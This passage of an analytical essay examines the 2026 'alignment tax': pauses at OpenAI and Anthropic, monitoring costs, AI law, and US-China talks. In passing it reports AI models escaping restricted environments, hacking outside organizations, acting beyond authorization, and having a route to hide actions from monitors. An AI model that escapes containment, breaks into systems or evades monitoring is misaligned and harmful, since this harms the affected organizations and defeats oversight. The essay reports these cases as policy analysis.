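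OpenAI also estimates in the post that monitoring inside the company adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. The design resembles Anthropic's classifiers, which add about 1%, but OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sequences of actions instead of single exchanges.

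That 20% is a share of the computing power used for the inference that OpenAI monitors, not of its whole budget. If that inference used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5% to the total. This would just reach the bottom of Christiano's range, provided he would count monitoring as alignment.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of its own agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

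Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

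OpenAI also held back a finished model. Its head of safety systems said on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

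Anthropic made similar sacrifices. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November it announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued.

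Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, but will still use it for safety and security research.

### How much time did the companies give up?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. The best score on the index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and a leading model has typically held first place for about seven weeks. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those two figures. The row on Anthropic's Mythos model comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back from February to June 2026.

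| Delay | Length | Index points | Multiple of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 | At least 0.9 |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 | 2.5 |
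| Christiano's forecast for subtle risks | 3–6 months | 3.5–7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Christiano's median bad case | 1–2 years | 14–28 | 7–15 |

The index points are upper limits because they assume that all progress stops during a delay, when in fact some continued. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but three days is worth only about 0.1 index points, compared with 1.6 for a full six-week stop.

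In the same model, the 14-day waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic followed the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Postponing one training run causes little delay if researchers can keep improving everything that will go into it, whereas the waiting period deprives them of their best tool. These estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic has so far adopted the rule only as an experiment.

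On a generous count, only Anthropic's delays reach Christiano's lower range. Its hold on Mythos and its pretraining delay add up to more than five months. OpenAI's total is 72 days, less than three months, even if we add its two-week pause to the whole period from the start of its September pause to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Christiano was forecasting a delay to AI as a whole, and the companies did not stop together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's September pause began. No recorded delay is close to the one to two years he forecast for a case in which the dangers were severe, though that forecast could still come true.

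### What were the companies paying for?

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of an alignment tax. OpenAI could have sold the model, but gave up some weeks of revenue because the model did things nobody had authorized. Even so, the size of the tax is uncertain, because the 50 days are counted from the announcement, not the planned release date, and some customers who wanted the new model probably used an older one in the meantime.

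The September pause was mostly about security. The problem was a configuration error, and OpenAI's remedies included software patches and a ban on internet access. A better-aligned model might not have exploited the error, so the pause was partly due to misalignment. But Christiano's definition of the tax excludes measures to confine a system that already has bad motives, and most of these remedies are measures of that kind.

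The August case is harder to classify. OpenAI isolated its experiments more strictly, which is security work. It also applied its alignment techniques at more stages of training and wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, which both count as alignment tax. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the two weeks each took.

According to Tech Trenches, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic explained its pretraining delay as a way to harden its defences against theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters). In November, Amodei gave better alignment as a second reason. Alignment doesn't make a model harder to steal, so only the second reason counts towards the alignment tax. Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until it has better classifiers to prevent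 misuse, but that delay is meant to deal with bad users rather than to improve alignment.

Some of this spending would have made sense even to a company that ignored alignment. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. A company that lets its products break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The unaligned baseline therefore includes a fair amount of monitoring and containment, and no published figures separate that spending from the tax.

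Political pressure may have contributed too. Amodei described Anthropic's steps as voluntary, but OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as the industry faced new demands for accountability. A company that expects regulation may act early in the hope of milder rules. It would still be doing something no law required, but this would be weaker evidence of what it would do without the pressure.

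Publicity is the hardest motive to rule out. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. Anthropic also released products as usual, including two new models ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

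The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus doesn't establish how much the delay cost.

OpenAI's August pause raised similar doubts. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports the suspicion that a company could use safety to explain a disappointing training run, an explanation that outsiders would struggle to disprove. Altman had said the pause would affect later releases but not the next ones. Investors were already unhappy that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion was far below Anthropic's reported figure of more than $11.5 billion. One could argue that a company in that position wouldn't slow down without good reason, or that it had a strong incentive to present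 any slowdown as responsible.

A good reputation can also offset part of the tax. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals take an interest in the practice when candidates cite it in turning down their job offers. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. If he is right about recruitment, those choices cost Anthropic less on net than the revenue it lost. Other companies then have a selfish reason to copy precautions, but only those that job candidates or customers can see.

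### Did they pay before or after something went wrong?

Most of the visible payments in 2026 followed an incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face.
- On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.
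- On 5 August came the news that a Meta model had hacked another company during a security test.
- On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause followed another breach. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

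Foresight did play some part. OpenAI's safety framework already defined a critical level of hacking ability, and on 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI then extended monitoring from training and evaluation to all of Astra's work with tools, an expense caused by a rule it had written in advance. Internal testing also caught problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had it, although by then the summer's incidents had led OpenAI to demand stronger evidence of alignment.

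Anthropic has the better claim to have acted early. It introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, though it was unsure whether its models had become dangerous enough to need them, and it held back Mythos starting in February 2026. Both steps came before the incidents in July. But the safeguards are aimed at misuse, so they show a willingness to make sacrifices for safety in general more than for alignment.

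The pretraining delay was partly voluntary. Amodei called it proactive and said it wasn't a response to a security or safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No new incident at Anthropic seems to have forced it. But it came after months of break-ins by AI models, including Anthropic's own, which had made such a precaution much easier to justify to staff and shareholders.

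Christiano was right that alarming failures would make companies slow down. Several models acted and their developers found out, which fits poorly with Alfour's view that an AI would wait until it was likely to succeed. But he had a takeover in mind, and none of these models was attempting one. The result looks most like one that worried Christiano, in which people know about the danger but can't easily fix or measure it, and get only a short delay before development continues.

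Larger costs may be coming. Exame reports that in late November employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. The companies were debating whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced such a decision. A company that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one, and Anthropic says internal use carries risks. The 14-day waiting period restricts internal use but exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

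## Can law and international agreement make everyone pay?

A law could remove that choice from Anthropic and impose the same waiting period on its rivals. Governments have several instruments for this, which differ in who bears the cost and what evidence they require.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | What someone has to verify | How a developer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | Every developer it covers, and customers through higher prices | That the developer took the required precaution | Do the bare minimum, or relabel existing work |
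| Audit | The developer, which usually pays the auditor | That the company did what its records claim | Pick a lenient auditor, or withhold records |
| Fine | The violator's shareholders | That a violation took place | Hide it, or pay the fine and keep the profit |
| Liability | Developers whose systems do harm, and their insurers | That the system caused the harm | Have too few assets to pay, or blame the user |
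| Licence | Every applicant, through tests and delay | That the system is safe enough, before release | Use the system only internally, or move abroad |
| Treaty | States, which pass the cost on to developers | That other states enforce the rules at home | Work for a state that cheats or never joined |

Without audits, a standard depends on companies reporting their own failures. Auditors also need a standard, because otherwise they can only compare a company with its own promises. Even with both, a company has little reason to comply unless violations lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

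Liability makes a developer count harm to other people as its own. In the four-developer model, each developer that skipped the tax lost 5 itself, caused the other three to lose 15 in total and did 30 in harm to the public. If the public could recover half its losses in court, a developer that skipped the tax would lose 20 instead of 5, so it would pay any tax below 20 without an agreement. If the public and the other developers could recover all their losses, it would pay any tax below 50. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability deters small disasters better than huge ones. Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). These could deter executives whose company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

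Licensing requires a company to show that a model is safe before selling it, so the regulator doesn't have to catch companies selling dangerous models. Because the company earns nothing from the model until it is licensed, it has a strong reason to pay for research that produces convincing evidence of safety. But without a reliable test for intent alignment, a regulator would have to license models on weaker evidence or refuse them all.

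### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

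The duty to mitigate risks comes close to requiring spending on alignment. The Act's preamble mentions failures of control over models that don't follow human intent, and the code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance lists loss of control among the risks to assess. But neither text sets a minimum budget, and a provider could try to meet the duty with better containment or monitoring instead.

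California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

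Both state laws require disclosure and process but set no minimum level of alignment. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. California's law also lets a company weaken a strong framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. It does make breaking such a pledge more expensive while the pledge is in force.

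The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). His administration has also opposed some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A Republican sponsored it, and a House committee approved it unanimously, but it died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

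Several proposals in Congress would replace state AI rules with federal ones. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a proposal to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors published a summary in November under which more protective state laws would stand. If Congress passed the override with weak federal duties, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

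Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in a mandatory risk framework for frontier developers. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither is large enough to override a veto, and the Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes most bills need there. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

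### What a 3% fine could deter

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the Commission can fine it up to €600 million. Under the penalty formula, the largest gain a fine can deter is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The last column applies the same calculation to New York's highest fine.

| Chance of having to pay | Largest gain deterred by €600 million | Largest gain deterred by $3 million |
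|---|---|---|
| 10% | €60 million | $0.3 million |
| 25% | €150 million | $0.75 million |
| 50% | €300 million | $1.5 million |
| 90% | €540 million | $2.7 million |

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. The Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so if sales have tripled since then, the fine equals less than four days of current sales.

Suppose the company has a new model that would add €2 billion a year to its sales. Skipping six weeks of alignment work gains it about €230 million, and the fine deters this if the chance of having to pay is at least 38%. Skipping three months gains €500 million, so the chance of having to pay must be at least 83%. Skipping six months gains €1 billion, and the fine can't deter that even if the Commission catches every violation.

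These figures overstate the gain somewhat, because running the model costs money and a company keeps only part of its sales as profit. But a company is also less likely to pay the full fine than to be detected, because the Commission must show that the violation was intentional or negligent and may impose less than the maximum. If the Commission detects half of all violations, proves 60% of those and imposes half the maximum on average, the expected fine is €90 million, not €300 million.

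An order to withdraw the model could be a bigger threat. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and all of them depend on the model, a six-month withdrawal costs it €2 billion. A one-in-four chance of such an order would offset a gain of €500 million. But the order would also hurt European customers, so the company might reasonably bet that the Commission won't issue it.

The state fines are too small to deter much by themselves. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales. The reports these laws require may matter more, because prosecutors, customers and people seeking damages can all use them. A disclosure rule with a small fine can therefore raise the chance that a developer pays under another rule.

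### From an open letter to an accord

In his September essay, Amodei used the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to the July 2026 open letter of that title. He argued that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. He said the models of that period couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes current models are useful to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

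He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs help from governments, because rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law.

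Amodei claims that companies could pace development together without losing commercial advantage. That holds for a company's position among its rivals but not for its total revenue, since every participant would start selling its next model later. The claim also doesn't account for developers that don't take part.

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees all three. The accord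 also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties, however, and sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply while one spends ten times as much on alignment as the other. In the penalty formula, the legal penalty for leaving is zero, so any deterrent has to come from embarrassment or fear of a stricter law.

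Amodei himself doesn't consider voluntary promises enough. In InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the second part of his essay, he welcomes the accord but argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its commitments. The legislation he outlined on 30 November would include:

- risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models internally, as well as before release;
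- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help to improve future models;
- power to block training or deployment if capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied. The wait would be roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. This package would close some of the escape routes in the first table, especially that of keeping an unlicensed model for a company's own research.

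Some critics consider even this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. For the systems it covers, a ban is equivalent to LessWrong's Max Tax, because the developer gives up everything the system would have earned. This would maximize both the incentive to cheat and the penalties or inspections needed to counter it.

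In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who is making the proposal. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and regulation can change those incentives. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection applies more to the accord than to the November proposals, which would let a government overrule Anthropic too.

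### Who checks?

Embedded evaluators matter because a fine deters more when violations are more likely to be caught. If outside inspectors catch one violation in ten and embedded ones catch half, a €600 million fine deters violations worth up to €60 million with outside inspectors and up to €300 million with embedded ones. As a precedent, Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's own staff.

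However, the accord lets each company choose its own evaluator, whereas a bank supervisor works for the state. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. That $200 million a year gives Accenture some reason not to upset Anthropic. A regulator could remove that incentive by collecting the fee from the company and choosing the evaluator itself. Licensing evaluators, as Amodei suggests, would help if the regulator were willing to withdraw a licence for a careless report.

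Even an independent evaluator may not be able to tell what a model is doing. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its monitors for a thousand hours and still not know whether the model evaded them. It is therefore much easier to verify that a company followed a process than that its model is aligned, which helps explain why the state laws are almost entirely about process.

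Verification between countries is harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement with two Cold War agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other states couldn't detect them. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. If a foreign inspector had only a 1% chance of noticing a violation, the penalty would have to be 100 times the gain to deter violations.

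Governments could instead limit something easier to observe, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre. A limit on chips would not cover improvements in software, and Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of incidents. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, with chip export controls not open to negotiation (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, the White House announced regular talks, due to resume by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' official statements are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one calls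 the subject AI. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

Neither promise obliges a developer to spend anything on alignment. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent's hope that the two sides will exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the nearest thing to a shared safety standard. Such an exchange would help reduce the alignment tax as well as get it paid, because developers in both countries could use a good testing method without having to invent it.

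The alert channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. California's reporting rule partly meets the first requirement, but the reports go to a state agency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, there was no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

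Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, when they met in Shenzhen that month, that a human should be involved in any major military action (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side has described a way to check it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two leaders evidently reached a modest understanding despite these restrictions, which might well prevent a more demanding one.

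A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models a race between two players and offers a way to think about what a larger agreement would need. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases both players pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In the fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to catch up.

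The article argues that Amodei's plan assumes Subversion, because he wants the United States to slow down while using export controls to hold China back. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than tightening controls. The controls could still give the leader more time to work on alignment, even if the laggard never agrees to anything, because a laggard with fewer chips needs longer to catch up.

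### The case against slowing down

Trump's main argument is that the winner in AI takes everything. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said after Amodei's first essay, and Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express reports that Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. VOA quotes him in Shenzhen describing AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and opposing "any form of globalist regulation". According to AP, he also sees the industry as driving the American stock market.

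His position on regulation is less settled than those remarks suggest. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both want regulations.

The argument about China is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a delay shorter than the American lead, and it doesn't apply to precautions that China also takes. The argument also assumes that the winner will control what it has built, since the United States would gain nothing from coming first if an American company lost control of its system.

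Washington resists the slowdown because it might help China, while Beijing's press objects that it might help the United States. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The plan gives some support to this reading, since it combines an offer of cooperation with a tighter blockade on chips.

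Other opponents worry about domestic competition. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only large, established companies can afford heavy regulation. Trump's question about why an industry would ask for rules has the same answer, since the rules may hurt the large companies' smaller rivals more. If compliance cost every company $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 10% at one earning $500 million.

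California avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company with enough computing power could train a dangerous model while having far fewer legal duties. The problem is harder to avoid with a limit on the pace of progress. If the leaders agree to slow down and newcomers are exempt, the newcomers catch up. Binding the newcomers too would keep the leaders ahead by law.

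### Did cheaper safety make agreement possible?

The timing suggests that incidents, rather than cost, were the deciding factor. The letter, Amodei's first essay, the accord and the dialogue all date from July to September 2026, when new security standards and monitoring were making safety more expensive for OpenAI. If cost had been decisive, agreement should have become harder that summer.

The incidents clearly influenced the agreements. Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The accord requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access other systems "in unintended ways". The main practical promise between Washington and Beijing is a channel for reporting incidents.

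In the four-developer model, an alarming incident can have the same effect as a smaller tax. At a tax of 7, nobody pays voluntarily if each skipped tax is expected to harm a developer by 5. If an incident persuades all four that the harm is really 8, they all pay. But their fear can fade if a year passes without another incident, while a method that lowers the tax keeps it low.

Cost seems to have influenced what the parties agreed to. They accepted publishing frameworks, hiring evaluators, reporting incidents and opening a hotline, all of which are cheap compared with holding back a model. The expensive measures, such as long waits and a power to block training, are still proposals. This fits Christiano's claim that a higher cost makes coordination harder. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the White House dislikes mandatory rules whatever they cost.

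Some of the commitments also added little burden because companies had already made them. Before signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators, and leading developers had published safety frameworks before California required them. Technical research on alignment had not made these precautions less burdensome. Companies had adopted them voluntarily, and the agreements then extended some of them to other companies.

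Elections may now matter more than either explanation. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters said the issues of AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. That figure combines worries about AI with worries about electricity bills and local construction, so it isn't a mandate specifically for alignment spending. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days will be a better test of how much cost matters, because it would require a far larger sacrifice than anything in the accord. If Congress passed it at the same cost after another serious incident, that would suggest cost had never been the main obstacle.

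## Should effort go first to reducing the tax or to paying it?

If the alignment tax isn't the main obstacle to agreement, people who want to prevent a catastrophe might do more good by working on agreements directly than by reducing the tax. But Christiano's case for research doesn't depend only on agreement requiring large sacrifices.

### The case for research first

A small team can work on alignment without anyone's permission, whereas an agreement needs the consent of the companies or states it binds. Lowering the tax also helps whether or not an agreement follows, because some developers will adopt a safer method voluntarily if they give up little by doing so, and any agreement requiring it will be easier to comply with. Many of the people who worry about AI risk are also trained in mathematics or machine learning and have no experience negotiating treaties.

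A good method may also last longer than an agreement. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for methods that keep working however powerful the underlying learning becomes. Developers could keep using such a method without new research, whereas governments have to enforce a treaty for as long as the danger lasts. A method that works only up to a certain level of capability lacks this advantage, because researchers must keep improving it as AI becomes more capable.

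In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano roughly estimated the value of one more alignment researcher. He guessed that failures of intent alignment make the future 10% worse in expectation, and that understanding the problem really well might cut this to 5%. One more person could perhaps contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he called a good deal. He called these numbers "very made up". They suggest that alignment research is worth doing, but he gave no matching estimate for someone who works on agreements.

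One objection is that the world will eventually have to learn to coordinate, because AI won't be the last dangerous technology. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepts that solving alignment only delays the need for global coordination, but argues that solving it is still very valuable. The model behind this argument also appears in his exchange with Wei Dai about complexity. In this model, P₁ is the chance of coordinating before dangerous AI arrives, and P₂ is the chance of coordinating before the next such danger.

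If P₁ is 0.2 and P₂ is 0.7, then in 20 of 100 possible worlds people coordinate before anyone builds dangerous AI, so a solution to alignment makes no difference. The solution saves the other 80, but if a later danger follows, people in only 50 of them learn to coordinate in time. The value of the solution then falls from 0.8 to P₂ − P₁ = 0.5.

A P₂ of 0.7 means that in five-eighths of the worlds where people failed to coordinate before AI, they succeed soon afterwards. Dai thought even one-half was far too high, and pointed out that Christiano had argued only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helps them create destructive technology.

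Christiano thought he and Dai could at least agree that destructive technologies are likely. The other problems that worried Dai, such as how AI systems can merge safely, would then mostly change how soon the next test comes. But if a later danger is that likely, the relevant value is P₂ − P₁, which depends on the number Dai disputed. Dai also replied that those other problems would be harder to coordinate on than a new weapon. Most AI systems, aligned or not, would want to prevent a technology that could destroy them all. But unaligned systems gain whenever aligned ones have to wait for people to think, so they have no reason to agree to wait.

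### The case for halting first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to prepare to halt frontier AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four paths:

- Countries jointly build the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which MIRI calls an "off switch", and may later use it to halt development.
- The United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide.
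- Governments regulate lightly and mostly leave companies to act as they see fit.
- Countries sabotage or threaten one another's AI projects to stop anyone from getting ahead.

MIRI thinks every path except the off switch carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, partly because AI could advance so quickly. *The Problem*, another MIRI text, argues that engineers can redesign a digital mind far more quickly than a human one, so AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, with each improvement helping them make the next. If so, researchers may have very little time between the first system in which they can see the real problem and one they can't control, and a halt would give them more.

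MIRI also lists dangers that fall outside Christiano's definition of alignment, including misuse, war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime. Alignment alone prevents none of these, since a dictator's AI can be perfectly aligned with the dictator. An agreement to restrict AI could reduce several of them, although whoever enforces it would gain a great deal of power.

The off switch is a more modest request than a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls a similar idea "building the brakes", meaning that the world should be able to slow down if stronger evidence shows it has to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such evidence appears, that a halt would then avoid a loss of 100, and that halting costs 30. The brakes are worth 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14, even though they would go unused four times out of five. If governments would act on the evidence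 only half the time, the brakes are worth 7, so they would be worth building at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 10.

In an online discussion of his 2016 post, Christiano imagined a much stronger version, in which a single authority could control powerful computers by guarding chip factories and data centres. It would need to watch only for criminal groups large enough to build their own. Some readers called this a dystopia, and one pointed out that controls on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. Christiano answered that those controls had stopped most states, and that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. He also doubted that such an authority could remain stable without significant progress on alignment. If he was right, even a permanent halt would eventually depend on alignment research.

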